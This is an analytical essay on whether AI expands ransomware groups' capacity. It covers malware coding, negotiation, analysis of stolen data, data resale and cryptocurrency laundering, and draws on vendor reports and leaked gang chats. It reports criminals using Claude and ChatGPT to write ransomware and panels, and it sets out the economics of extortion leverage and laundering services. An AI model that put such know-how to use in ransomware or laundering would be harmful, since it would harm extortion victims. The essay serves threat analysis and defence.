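People often worry that AI models will write ransomware, and many criminals do ask them to. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, while users of only 54 had used it to move through a victim's network.

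These figures show what people ask for, which may not be what they lack. Honest programmers also use AI heavily for coding because models are good at it. The sample covers all kinds of malicious activity, not just ransomware, and Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail.

Whether coding limits a ransomware group depends on the software. The group has to write its encryption program only once, but someone has to keep the control panels, servers and intrusion tools working.

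### The encryption program

One programmer can supply the software for a large group. Check Point Research found that zeta88, the administrator of The Gentlemen, built and maintained the group's ransomware, the system that produces new copies of it, and the control panel. The researchers collected samples from 29 of the group's attacks and found eight different contact IDs in them, including the administrator's own. By then the group had publicly named 412 victims.

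Even people outside a ransomware service could get the software without programming well before they could ask a chatbot for it. In June 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone leaked the builder for the Babuk ransomware, a tool that lets users make customised copies without touching the code. The source code leaked in September. The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators* reports that security researchers later traced ten ransomware families to that code. Cisco Talos lists similar leaks from Conti, LockBit and Chaos.

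These leaks are the closest thing to a test of what happens when coding is no longer a barrier. Talos saw many new strains appear, but the people behind several of them demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while well-known groups typically demanded millions. Talos suggests that these newcomers may have been working alone and testing their software cautiously. RA Group, however, used Babuk's leaked code for double extortion against companies in several countries, including the United States and South Korea, so the code was good enough for serious attacks.

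The comparison is rough because demands are not payments and some of the newcomers may have targeted individuals, who can't pay much. Still, if code had been the main obstacle, more of the newcomers should have looked like RA Group.

In early 2025, Allender and Sirokova (2025) found a channel promoting itself as Babuk Locker, although the original group had shut down in 2021. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* calls the revival fake. Babuk's code had been publicly available for years by then, so the people behind the channel probably wanted the group's reputation.

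Leading groups reuse code too. In 2024, Black Basta's leader wanted new ransomware based on Conti's source code and thought one developer could write it within a month, according to Trellix. The developer's plan was more cautious, with a first version in June and the first attacks in September. According to the RUSI commentary, criminals have little incentive to redesign malware that still works, and when modern ransomware took off in the late 2010s, it relied on many elements that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. This fits the view of Hughes and colleagues that coding is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime.

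Black Basta's pay, however, suggests that good developers are hard to replace. The leader said that the existing developer received 10% of the ransoms and had bought an apartment and a car. A gang probably wouldn't pay that much for a skill it could easily find elsewhere. But the leader offered the developer of the new ransomware only 5%, plus $100,000 from the first victim, and wanted to hide the project from the existing developer. Some of the money may therefore have been for loyalty and silence. Gang leaders could have trouble finding good programmers they trust, even if there are plenty of good programmers.

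### Keeping everything running

Ransomware groups usually have to keep working on their software. LockBit went from a prototype in 2019 to a third version that ran on several operating systems. *Inside LockBit* found that recent versions had more ways to avoid detection than earlier ones. Black Basta's coder spent two years on a private program for controlling compromised machines.

The Gentlemen also had to maintain ordinary office systems. Ransom-ISAC says the group abandoned one chat system in November 2025, ran two servers of the replacement side by side for a while, and by April 2026 was planning to move to a third. After its chats leaked in May, the group announced a new communications structure, new storage and changes to the ransomware.

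This upkeep complicates the capacity model, which assumed that the invented group's software worked and could support 200 attacks a month. If security products start blocking the software, or a bug breaks its encryption, that capacity can drop to almost nothing until a programmer fixes the problem. Coding can therefore be the bottleneck for a few weeks, even in a group that has far more coding capacity than it needs for the rest of the year.

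Black Basta had a failure of this kind when it attacked Ascension, an American hospital network, in 2024. The group discovered that it had not encrypted the data correctly, and the decryption key it provided apparently did not work properly either. It planned to demand money for the stolen patient data instead. It is unclear whether the fault was in the program or in how someone used it.

After the Ascension attack, Black Basta's leader feared retaliation from American law enforcement and wanted new ransomware that researchers could not connect to the old brand. AI could help a group in this position develop a replacement sooner, but the benefit depends on whether the group can keep attacking in the meantime. Black Basta planned to continue its old operation while it developed the new ransomware, so a delay of a month or two might have done it little harm. The leaked chats end just when the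 first attacks with the new software were due.

AI may also reduce the routine work of keeping tools usable. Aur0ra's suspected testing is one example, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that automated similar work.

### How much time AI saved

The leaked chats contain examples of AI helping with code. When a supporting program written by one of Black Basta's developers crashed on one type of computer, the developer used ChatGPT to find and fix the error. The leader also told the group's main coder to use ChatGPT to translate existing tools into another programming language. Trellix does not report how well the translated tools worked.

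Both could already program. ChatGPT probably saved them some hours of tedious work, but nobody recorded how many. It might have helped more with tasks outside their experience. For instance, Black Basta's leader thought the group's control panel was poorly designed because the coder had little design experience. A control panel is mostly ordinary web software, which is common in language models' training data.

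In the leaked chats, The Gentlemen's administrator, zeta88, claimed to have "vibe-coded" a panel in three days, meaning that a language model wrote most of the code from plain-language instructions. Check Point describes it as the service's entire administration panel, while KELA calls it only a panel. According to KELA, zeta88 stressed that a person has to understand the AI's output and correct it by hand. A beginner might therefore have needed much longer than an experienced administrator like zeta88, or never noticed the mistakes.

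There is no record of how long the panel would have taken without AI. If it would have taken 20 eight-hour working days, AI saved 17 of them, or 136 hours. That is about 20 minutes for each of the 412 victims the group had named by May 2026, far less than the hours or days an affiliate may spend inside one network.

An average like this could understate the benefit, because zeta88 also chose targets, managed payouts and negotiations, and took part in some attacks. If affiliates were waiting for zeta88 to hand out work, which is disputed, zeta88's time was the bottleneck. Freeing 17 days of it from coding could then have led to more attacks.

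### A seller who could not program

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) provides the strongest case that AI brings new people into the business. It describes a UK-based seller who had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The prices ranged from $400 to $1,200, and ransomware with a console for managing victims cost $800.

Anthropic concluded that the seller did not seem able to write the encryption or fix technical problems without Claude's help, but its analysts judged the ransomware capable. The company banned the account and wrote that people with few technical skills were using AI for work that would once have taken years of training, including ransomware development.

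The uplift from AI is much smaller than it first looks when compared with the leaked builders, which had been available for more than three years. However, AI let the seller offer new ransomware instead of a copy of Babuk, which may matter to buyers who worry that security products already recognise the old strains.

Anthropic says the seller successfully marketed the ransomware, but does not report how many buyers, victims or ransoms there were. An advertisement on a criminal forum is weak evidence that anyone bought the software. Even a sale would be weak evidence of a successful attack, because the buyer would still have needed a way into a company and someone who could work inside its network.

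The prices also suggest that software is a small part of what affiliates want. If one victim in five pays $400,000, a service's 10% cut averages $8,000 per attack, ten times the price of the $800 kit, which a buyer could presumably use more than once. Yet experienced attackers join services. They may value the brand, the leak site and the maintenance, and with a percentage fee they owe nothing when a victim refuses to pay. They may also doubt that an unknown seller's software will unlock the files after a victim has paid.

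That distrust would be reasonable here. If a customer found a fault, the seller would have had to ask a model to fix it, which after the ban would have required another account or another model. A seller like this could probably produce a first version much more easily than maintain it for years.

The same report describes a second developer, a Russian speaker who knew Windows internals well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware for stealing data rather than encrypting it. Within two hours of Claude generating the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic says may mean the malware was already in use. They do not prove that anyone became a victim, but they are more evidence of use than Anthropic reports for the ransomware seller, and this developer already had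 real expertise.

### Later evidence about newcomers

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The profit-seeking criminals in its section on cyberattacks mostly stole data and demanded money for it, and none of the cases resembles the ransomware seller. This is only weak evidence that such sellers have become rare, because Anthropic picked the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Guru and colleagues also report that Anthropic now blocks ransomware development requests on its most capable models, so sellers may have gone elsewhere.

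A hacktivist, someone who breaks into systems for political reasons, worked alone with Claude to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen records. This is the report's clearest example of what one person can now build. A ransomware group could use the same kind of help to build panels and leak sites with fewer staff.

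SentinelLABS believes that language models already let people with low or moderate skills build working tools and even the infrastructure for a ransomware service. It also sees small, short-lived groups replacing large brands, which is consistent with the 42 new names that Check Point counted in the third quarter of 2026. But leaked code also makes it easier to start a brand, and SentinelLABS attributes the decline of the large brands to police pressure and sanctions. It also warns that nearly everything outsiders know about criminals' use of AI comes from the model providers, with occasional traces found by victims. Some apparent examples of criminal use are not criminal. SentinelLABS found strong signs that MalTerminal, which uses a commercial model to generate ransomware code, was made by a security researcher or company.

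Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the use of AI shifted slightly away from writing malware. Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of people developing their own tools fell by 12%, while attempts to list the accounts in a network, usually a sign that the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%. Changes in what Anthropic detects could explain part of this shift. CGTN (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the telecoms company Verizon, which reviewed more than 31,000 security incidents and judged that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up attackers' techniques. However, Verizon's report includes some of Anthropic's results, so the two findings are not independent.

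## Negotiating and making use of stolen data

By the time negotiations begin, the affiliate has done most of the work but earned nothing from the attack. The attack's revenue depends on whether the victim pays and how much. AI could raise the chance of payment or the amount by improving the attackers' messages, or by finding something in the stolen files that the victim badly wants to keep private.

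### Why victims pay

Whether a victim pays depends heavily on the state of its backups, which a negotiator cannot change. In the Dutch police reports that Meurs and colleagues studied, 6% of victims who could restore everything from backups paid, compared with 16% of those who could restore part of their data and 28% of those with no backups. The rate was highest, at 48%, among victims who had backups but could not use them after the attack. One possible reason is that companies that make backups have more valuable data, so losing both copies hurts them more.

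The size of the ransom paid also depends on whether the victim has insurance and whether the attackers stole data. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, analysed 382 attacks and treated payment as two decisions, first whether to pay and then how much. Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid 2.8 times as much as those without, and those whose data had been stolen paid 5.5 times as much as those whose data had not. The paper's introduction gives 2.7 and 4.4 instead, so these figures are best read as approximate.

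It is less clear whether data theft also makes victims more likely to pay. The Record reports that 40% of victims paid when attackers had stolen data, compared with a quarter when they had not. But according to GÉANT's summary of the same research, *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims*, data theft had no effect on how often victims paid. Both could be right if attackers tend to steal data from companies that were already more likely to pay.

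Payments rose surprisingly little with a victim's revenue, by only 0.12% for each 1% increase. At that rate, a company with ten times the revenue of an otherwise similar one would pay about a third more. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) also reports that attackers who tailor their work to large companies spend much more and get paid less often, despite demanding more. Using AI to reach richer victims may therefore bring in less than one would expect from their revenue.

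The victim also has to believe that paying will help. Attackers can prove they have a working key by unlocking a few files for free, but they cannot prove they have deleted every copy of the stolen data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market-intelligence company, and reportedly received a ransom for deleting it. A second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data, so Klue's customers still faced threats.

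Ransomware groups have a better record of keeping promises to unlock files. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines 481 attacks, most of them Dutch, in which 119 victims paid. Three of those who paid never received a key, and eight received one that at first did not work or worked only partly. At least nine faced another demand after paying. These figures are probably minimums because the case records are incomplete.

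### What happens in the chats

Meurs and colleagues also examined 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 groups. No victim paid in the 43 chats with ten messages or fewer, while about 44% paid in those with 51 to 100 messages. The longer chats may be a result of victims' willingness to pay, since victims who intend to pay have more to discuss, including the price and how to unlock their files. A chatbot that kept victims talking might therefore not lead more of them to pay. In the case records, negotiations that lasted more days ended in payment less often, possibly because victims who write only occasionally over several weeks are stalling rather than seeking a deal.

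In the case records, victims who faced a high demand and then got a discount paid more often than victims who faced a low fixed price. The researchers attribute this mainly to selection, because attackers bargain with victims they consider worth the time, and uninterested victims drop out before anyone offers a discount. In the transcripts, however, larger opening demands were associated with fewer payments once the researchers accounted for the number of messages and the discount. A group therefore can't count on earning more by opening with a higher demand.

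LockBit gave an average discount of 7.7% and received payment in 6.7% of its transcripts. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of roughly 20–40%, and 31–35% of their victims paid. The researchers suggest that LockBit's inflexibility cost it money, though the groups may also have had different kinds of victims. If the researchers are right, LockBit could have earned more by giving larger discounts, without help from AI.

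Much of the negotiation is routine. Common topics in the LockBit chats that *Inside LockBit* analysed included introductions and demands, free test decryptions, prices, threats about stolen data and instructions for unlocking files. The researchers concluded that affiliates followed something close to a shared playbook. Affiliates also used information from stolen files. Several told victims that their insurance contracts would cover the ransom, and one cited a victim's bank balance.

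Finding a victim's insurance contract may help attackers less than they expect. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) models the bargaining mathematically. Insurance gives a company more money to pay with, but it also leaves the company better off if it refuses. In the model, insurance lowers demands when attackers can see the contract, because they know the company can hold out. When they cannot see it, insurance can raise payments by companies that are short of cash. Insured victims did pay more in the Dutch data, but the researchers did not record whether the attackers had seen the policies.

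### A ransom of $190,000

Blurry screenshots in The Gentlemen's leaked chats appear to show a successful negotiation. According to Check Point Research, the group opened at $250,000 and settled for $190,000, 24% less. Under the group's usual terms, the affiliates would have received $171,000 and the core team $19,000.

A negotiator who conceded nothing would have earned the group another $60,000, or 32% more, if the victim had still paid. The screenshots do not show the most the victim would have paid, which could have been $250,000 or only $190,000. Better wording could have made the group sound more patient or prevented a misunderstanding that delayed the deal, but it could not have changed whether the victim had working backups, how much money it had, or how embarrassing the stolen files were.

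The group's opening demand may also have been too low. To know that, the group would have needed better information about the victim, and gathering that information is a different task from writing better messages.

Persuading a victim who would otherwise refuse to pay is worth more to a ransomware group than avoiding a discount. If two victims in ten pay $190,000 each, the group takes in $380,000. Getting both to pay the full $250,000 would raise that total to $500,000, while getting a third victim to pay $190,000 would raise it to $570,000.

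In one case from the same leak, a tailored message seems to have failed. In April 2026, a British software consultancy reported a breach. The Gentlemen's administrator, zeta88, drafted a letter to the company that listed what the group claimed to have stolen and emphasised possible violations of data-protection law. Two weeks later, the group named the consultancy on its leak site, so the company had probably refused to pay. The company may have had other reasons to refuse, but the letter was already specific, so it is not obvious that an AI system could have written a more effective one.

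### Drafting and chatbots

The administrator also drafted a general follow-up letter about the costs of refusing to pay, which the group could adapt for any company. Once a group has a template like this, AI saves it only the time needed to adapt the text. A language model could also help attackers who write poor English make their messages clearer, though they had machine translation long before.

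Some groups have used chatbots for the first part of a negotiation, as Coker reports in an account of Bob McArdle's November 2026 talk. Coker gives no figures for the time these chatbots saved or the ransoms they helped to collect. Chatbots could reply faster than people. LockBit used a standard chat message to warn victims that an answer might take several hours because of time differences. But many LockBit victims never wrote anything, and faster replies would make no difference to them.

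Chatbots could help most when a group has too many victims to talk to, as Cl0p may have had after the MOVEit attack. However, mass data theft has become less profitable for other reasons. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in Cl0p's first such campaign, which affected more than 100 organisations and probably earned tens of millions of dollars. At the time, many victims saw payment as a practical way to end the problem. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports that Coveware now thinks groups may return to encryption because data theft alone has become so much less lucrative.

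In the model that Meurs and colleagues propose, attackers set a fixed price when they expect haggling to cost more than it would bring in. If a chatbot made haggling almost free, they could adjust the price for small victims too. The gains might add up across thousands of attacks, but the sums are small. A group like eCh0raix, which asks for about €750, would have to collect from hundreds of extra victims to match one ransom of $190,000.

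### Reading the stolen files

Lyne and MacColl, writing for RUSI, think AI could matter more after the theft than during the break-in. Attackers often take entire databases but lack the people, knowledge and English to find the valuable parts in time to use them, so they miss data that could raise their income.

If an affiliate steals 500,000 documents and someone spends one minute on each, reading them all takes more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Negotiations may last only a week or two. A language model could go through the files in that time and produce a short list for a person to check.

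Even without a language model, attackers can search stolen files for likely words instead of reading every page, and LockBit's affiliates found insurance contracts and bank statements in some victims' files. A language model would help most when an important document contains no obvious search term, or when its importance becomes clear only alongside other documents. It could also misread a file, and a threat based on that mistake might convince victims, who know their own business, that the attackers do not understand what they have.

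There is little evidence that ransomware groups use AI at this stage. Lyne and MacColl cite a report by the security company GuidePoint on FulcrumSec, a group that mainly steals data and threatens to publish it. FulcrumSec used a language model to search stolen data for leverage, then used what it found when negotiating with the victim. Lyne and MacColl do not say whether the victim paid, and they treat it as an open question whether payment rates will improve. McArdle also said that attackers use AI to identify a victim's most important data, but Coker's report includes no examples.

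The Gentlemen's proposal to sort stolen files with an open-weight model apparently went no further than discussion. In the chats that Check Point read, one member, Protagor, wrote, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." The conversation is good evidence that the members found sorting files tedious, and perhaps that they thought it was costing them money, but it does not help much in estimating what they would have earned by sorting them better.

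Attackers can also avoid reading most of what they steal by choosing victims whose files are nearly all sensitive. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's cases rose 176% to about $1.88 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. Coveware attributes the gap mainly to a handful of very large payments for stolen data, many of them connected to the Silent Ransom group's campaign against law firms. The attackers pretended to be IT support staff on the phone and sometimes walked into the firms' offices.

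Silent Ransom's success supports part of RUSI's argument by showing that some victims will pay a great deal to keep files private. But the group succeeded by targeting law firms, not by sorting through the files of ordinary companies. The refrigerator maker in the invented attack may have no document whose leak would frighten it as much as a leak of client secrets would frighten a law firm. In that case, an AI system would help the attackers most by identifying that the negotiation isn't worth their time.

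### Fewer victims are paying

Better analysis of stolen data raises ransomware groups' income only if it changes what victims do, and victims have been paying less often. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives the share of cases that ended in payment at Coveware, which Veeam owns. Veeam notes that these cases are not a representative sample of all attacks.

| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
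|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| 2025 | 27% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 2026 | 23% | 19% | | |

The 19% payment rate in the second quarter of 2026 was the lowest on record. Among victims who faced only data theft, the rate was 15%. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI will make stolen data more profitable, because attackers depend most on the data in these cases. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) found that groups focused on encryption accounted for a disproportionate share of the cases that ended in payment.

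Attackers can earn more even when fewer victims pay. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the payment rate fell from 26% to 19%, but the average payment rose from $1.13 million to $1.88 million. Multiplying the two gives average earnings per case, including cases where the victim didn't pay, of about $294,000 in 2025 and $357,000 in 2026. But the law-firm payments explain much of the increase in the average payment, and Coveware describes attackers who spent time deceiving people, not attackers who used AI to read files.

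By contrast, GuidePoint's own negotiation clients paid less on average. In *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, Hinton (2026) reports that the share of these clients who paid fell from 50% in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21% a year later. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the average across all clients, including those who paid nothing, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. Only about six clients paid in the later quarter, so one or two different decisions would have changed the result considerably.

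Surveys give much higher payment rates. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted said they paid. This differs from Coveware's figure partly because the two companies count different groups of victims. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in the survey, so if nobody else paid, about 27% of all victims did. The 48% is also close to Sophos' four-year average, so the decline in Coveware's cases looks less universal. Over the past year, however, the share of victims with encrypted data who recovered it from backups rose by 12 percentage points to 66%.

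None of these figures separates attackers who used AI from those who did not. AI analysis could be helping attackers even as payment rates fall, if victims' better backups and growing distrust of criminals outweigh its effect. A better test would compare similar victims of the same group, only some of whom received threats based on AI analysis of their files. FulcrumSec's negotiations might eventually allow such a comparison, but one published case is not enough.

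### Selling what the victim will not buy

Attackers could also look for buyers other than the victim. In March 2026, criminals launched Leak Bazaar, a dark-web market for data stolen in ransomware attacks, according to RUSI. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to be useful for selling stolen data because groups have a huge backlog of it. Language models could help them turn a disorganised archive into something a buyer can use. McArdle expects the sale of stolen data to grow alongside extortion in 2027.

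Resale could matter because it lets a group earn money from victims who refuse to pay. Suppose the invented group completes ten attacks a month, eight victims refuse to pay, and the group sells each one's data for $10,000. That would add $80,000, or 10%, to its monthly income of $800,000. The price is a guess, and RUSI reports neither prices nor completed sales on Leak Bazaar. Most company files may be worth far more to the company than to anyone else.

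Groups can also use stolen data themselves. In the British consultancy's files, The Gentlemen found an internal document about its work for a Turkish company, and they used the document when they attacked that company. They then planned to publish proof that the consultancy's data had helped them, so that the Turkish company would consider suing the consultancy. The group did not need AI to make the connection. The Turkish company also appeared on the leak site, so it probably did not pay a ransom despite the extra pressure.

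Reselling data could also damage the extortion business. Victims have more reason to pay if they believe payment will prevent a sale, but less if they expect the attackers to sell the files anyway. LockBit's failure to delete data has already given victims grounds to expect a sale even if they pay, and a busy market for stolen files would strengthen that expectation.

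## Collecting and laundering the ransom

A ransom of $400,000 would be hard to collect through banks, which check their customers' identities and can often freeze or reverse a transfer once the victim calls the police. Cryptocurrency made large ransoms practical because the victim can send it across a border within about an hour, no bank can reverse the payment, and the attackers can receive it without giving a name.

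Most groups ask for Bitcoin, which even people with little technical knowledge can buy. Stablecoins, whose value follows that of an ordinary currency, would avoid Bitcoin's price swings, but their issuers can freeze them. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that issuers often do this when they learn of criminal use, and that ransomware payments are still mostly in Bitcoin.

Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, but a public ledger records every transfer, so anyone can trace the coins. To spend a ransom, attackers usually have to sell their coins through an exchange or a broker, and large exchanges check their customers' identities. If investigators trace the ransom to an account, they may learn the owner's name and seize the balance. Attackers therefore pay launderers to obscure the trail. They have to trust these launderers, because they hand over the money first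 and can't go to court if it doesn't come back.

### Tracing Conti's money

Gray and colleagues inferred $83.9 million in likely ransoms from round-percentage splits. They attributed $26.5 million of this to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, because the addresses involved were in use before March 2020, and the other $57.4 million to Conti. The gang's share ranged from 5% to 40% across the 17 confirmed Conti addresses that showed a split, and it was 20% at nine of them.

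About 77% of the total, or $64.8 million, came from a single cluster of addresses whose owner is unknown. The researchers suspect the owner is a trading desk or a negotiation firm that buys Bitcoin for victims, because confirmed Conti ransoms also came from the cluster. If the owner had some other business with criminals, many of these payments might not be ransoms.

The cluster and Gemini, an American exchange, supplied over 90% of the payments the researchers identified, and the researchers see these sources as a good place to intervene. But they inferred payments only when the money came from the cluster or a reputable exchange, which explains some of the concentration. The two sources account for 98% of the inferred payments but only about 70% of the confirmed ones, which did not have to meet this condition. The concentration is also on the victims' side, where companies buy the coins,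 so it is not evidence that Conti had trouble spending them.

Where the money went is better evidence about laundering. About $30 million of the ransoms went to two large exchanges that check identities, though illicit exchanges had run accounts at both, so some of the money may have passed through middlemen. Wallets from the leaked chats also sent $4.3 million to Gemini. The researchers concluded that some members may have tried to hide their money but that the group had no systematic practice of doing so. If laundering had been holding Conti back, its members would probably have been more careful about where they sent their coins. But these payments date from before 2022, and exchanges may have become stricter since.

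### Tracing LockBit's money

*Inside LockBit* followed much smaller sums. Its authors started with the Bitcoin addresses that affiliates had given victims in the leaked chats. Nineteen had received money, a total of 6.77 bitcoin, worth roughly $700,000 at the price in late May 2025. (By coincidence, 19 addresses in the database's separate list had also received money.)

In most cases, about 20% of a payment went to an address and stayed there, and the other 80% was transferred onward. The researchers infer that the 20% was the core team's commission, which matches the terms LockBit offered. The 80% presumably belonged to the affiliate.

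In 11 cases, the researchers could follow the larger part from the original address. In seven of those, it ended up in one of two addresses that appear to belong to different exchanges. Each address has received more than 200,000 bitcoin, so the exchanges probably use them to pool many customers' deposits. Several affiliates, or middlemen working for them, may just have had accounts at the same two exchanges. The researchers describe "industrial-scale cash-out pipelines", but 6.77 bitcoin is too little evidence for that.

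Their interpretation also assumes that the exchanges have been identified correctly and that the affiliate still owned the coins when they arrived there. The ledger records that coins moved, but not whether their owner changed. If an affiliate had sold the coins to a broker for cash, and the broker had then deposited them, the trail could look the same.

### How much victims pay

Ransomware payments totaled a little over $800 million in 2025, according to the latest full-year estimates. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives $820 million, 8% less than in 2024. *International Operation Dismantles EUR 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6* (2026), from TRM Labs, another tracing company, gives about $850 million and describes payments as steady.

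The 8% fall may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million and later raised the estimate to $892 million. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024.

American financial firms also report ransom payments to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) says reported payments fell by a third in 2024, to $734 million. The number of incidents fell by only 2%, so the average amount per incident also fell by almost a third.

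All these totals measure what victims send, before any laundering, so steady payments do not rule out a problem at this stage. If launderers were scarce, the totals could stay the same while money that criminals couldn't safely spend built up in their wallets.

### A few services handle much of the money

According to TRM Labs, between 600 and 760 services receive ransomware money each year, but the five largest take 42–57% of it. The company attributes this concentration to criminals' need for reliable services that can handle large sums. Criminals who have to hand over their money up front also have good reason to choose a launderer others have already used.

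Police can disrupt many ransomware groups at once by taking down a laundering service they share. On 10 June 2026 they took down AudiA6, which had received money from 20 ransomware groups, including BlackCat, LockBit and The Gentlemen. According to a Europol announcement, republished by FDIC OIG as *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026), the service is suspected of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025.

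Much less of that money has a proven link to ransomware. *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026), from the US Internal Revenue Service, puts deposits since 2021 at about $390 million. Only $19 million came directly from known illicit sources, though more arrived indirectly. TRM Labs linked $63 million to ransomware, less than 8% of what victims pay in a single year.

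AudiA6 was a choke point, but targeting it took considerable work. American agents made undercover transactions with the service between December 2022 and May 2026, and the final operation involved authorities from 11 countries. Still, investigating 20 ransomware groups separately would probably have taken far more work.

Criminals also adapt to police action. The top five services' share fell to 42% in 2023, after police disrupted several important ones, but was back at 51% by 2025. Money also moved from mixers to bridges, which transfer value between the ledgers of different cryptocurrencies. Mixers received $152 million of ransomware money in 2021 and $48 million in 2024, while bridges received $100 million in 2025. Bridges have many lawful users, so police would find it harder to justify shutting one down.

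### Does laundering limit income?

In the hypothetical capacity example, a launderer who could handle only three ransoms a month eventually limited the group's income. That limit is too strict for ransoms paid in Bitcoin. Thieves who used money mules had to move money before a bank reversed the transfer, but nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, so a ransomware group can accept a fourth ransom and leave it in a wallet until the launderer has time.

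Laundering therefore limits income only if the wait makes the group attack less or lose money. The group might run out of cash for logins and wages, or police might seize the cryptocurrency before the group can launder it. The Justice Department announced that it had seized over $2.8 million in cryptocurrency, equal to about seven ransoms of $400,000, from a wallet controlled by one man charged with using Zeppelin ransomware.

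The low fees for laundering suggest that it is not very scarce. AudiA6 charged between 3% and 10%, according to Europol's announcement, and returned the money within about an hour. The American complaint cites an advertisement with a maximum fee of 5%. Even at 10%, a launderer would earn only $40,000 from the refrigerator maker's whole $400,000 ransom, while the affiliate's 90% share would be $360,000 before laundering and other expenses. If launderers were the scarcest people in the business, they could probably charge much more. But these fees cover only exchanging suspicious cryptocurrency for cleaner cryptocurrency, and criminals may have to pay again to turn it into cash.

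Some LockBit affiliates seem to have been willing to pay more for privacy. They offered victims a discount of about 20% for paying in Monero, which would be worth $80,000 on a $400,000 ransom, twice AudiA6's highest fee. They may have feared being identified years later, a risk that paying a launderer does not remove. Or they may have set the Bitcoin price high to make the Monero offer look generous.

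Overall laundering capacity also seems plentiful. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 100 times the total of all ransoms. Chinese-language networks alone handled $16.1 billion. Not all of these launderers would accept ransomware money, which can attract unusual police attention, and a Russian-speaking affiliate may not know which ones to trust.

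Groups can also divide the laundering among many people. Gray and colleagues found 419 addresses that Conti used for salaries, which had received $21.9 million. Conti paid in Bitcoin, which left its staff, some of whom did not know they were working for criminals, to convert their own wages into ordinary money. Affiliates who receive their share directly have to do the same, so a large ransomware service does not necessarily depend on a single launderer.

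In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of three laundering services run by Sergei Ivanov, a Russian, and the US sanctioned him and one of the services (Recorded Future, *Dark Covenant 3.0*, 2025). About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of roubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future, a security company, argues that Russia treats launderers as expendable but protects ransomware leaders who are useful to its intelligence services.

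After these seizures, some users of a criminal forum hesitated to use similar services. But victims paid about as much in 2025 as in 2024, so there is no clear sign that groups gave up ransoms because they had lost launderers. Payments stagnated while claimed attacks rose by 50%, which Chainalysis attributes partly to action against laundering networks, better incident response and more regulatory scrutiny, without separating their effects. Victims' growing refusal to pay explains more directly why payments didn't rise with attacks.

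The AudiA6 operation is too recent and too small to settle the question. Police froze or seized about €778,000 in cryptocurrency, roughly 0.2% of what they suspect the service of laundering. AudiA6 returned money within about an hour, so it probably held little of its customers' money at any one time, and the groups that lost this convenient service may not have lost many ransoms.

The leaks contain little evidence of delays. Gray and colleagues describe many requests for pay but no backlog of ransoms waiting for a launderer. But Conti's members rarely mentioned ransom addresses in their chats, so a backlog could have gone unrecorded. In the LockBit payments, the larger share sometimes was not moved for up to about a week. The researchers suggest that the group was waiting in case another payment arrived. A busy launderer could have caused the same delay, but a week's wait would have done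 the group little harm.

For established groups, laundering looks more like a cost and a risk than a limit on income. It could still hold back a small group that depends on one person, or newcomers who cannot tell an honest launderer from one who will keep their money.

### What AI could change

AI could most obviously help launderers by forging identity documents for exchange accounts. AudiA6 relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts, and investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to them. According to Europol's announcement, which does not mention AI, the accounts came from stolen or purchased identities and recruited intermediaries. If one service could obtain so many identities without forging them, forged ones might save it money without greatly increasing the amount it could launder. Forgeries would matter more if exchanges became good at spotting stolen and purchased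 identities but not forged ones.

AI could also automate administration, such as answering customers, keeping accounts and chasing late payments. Hughes and colleagues count turning proceeds into usable money among the boring tasks that keep criminal businesses small. But AudiA6 already took only about an hour, and simple software can divide a ransom 20/80.

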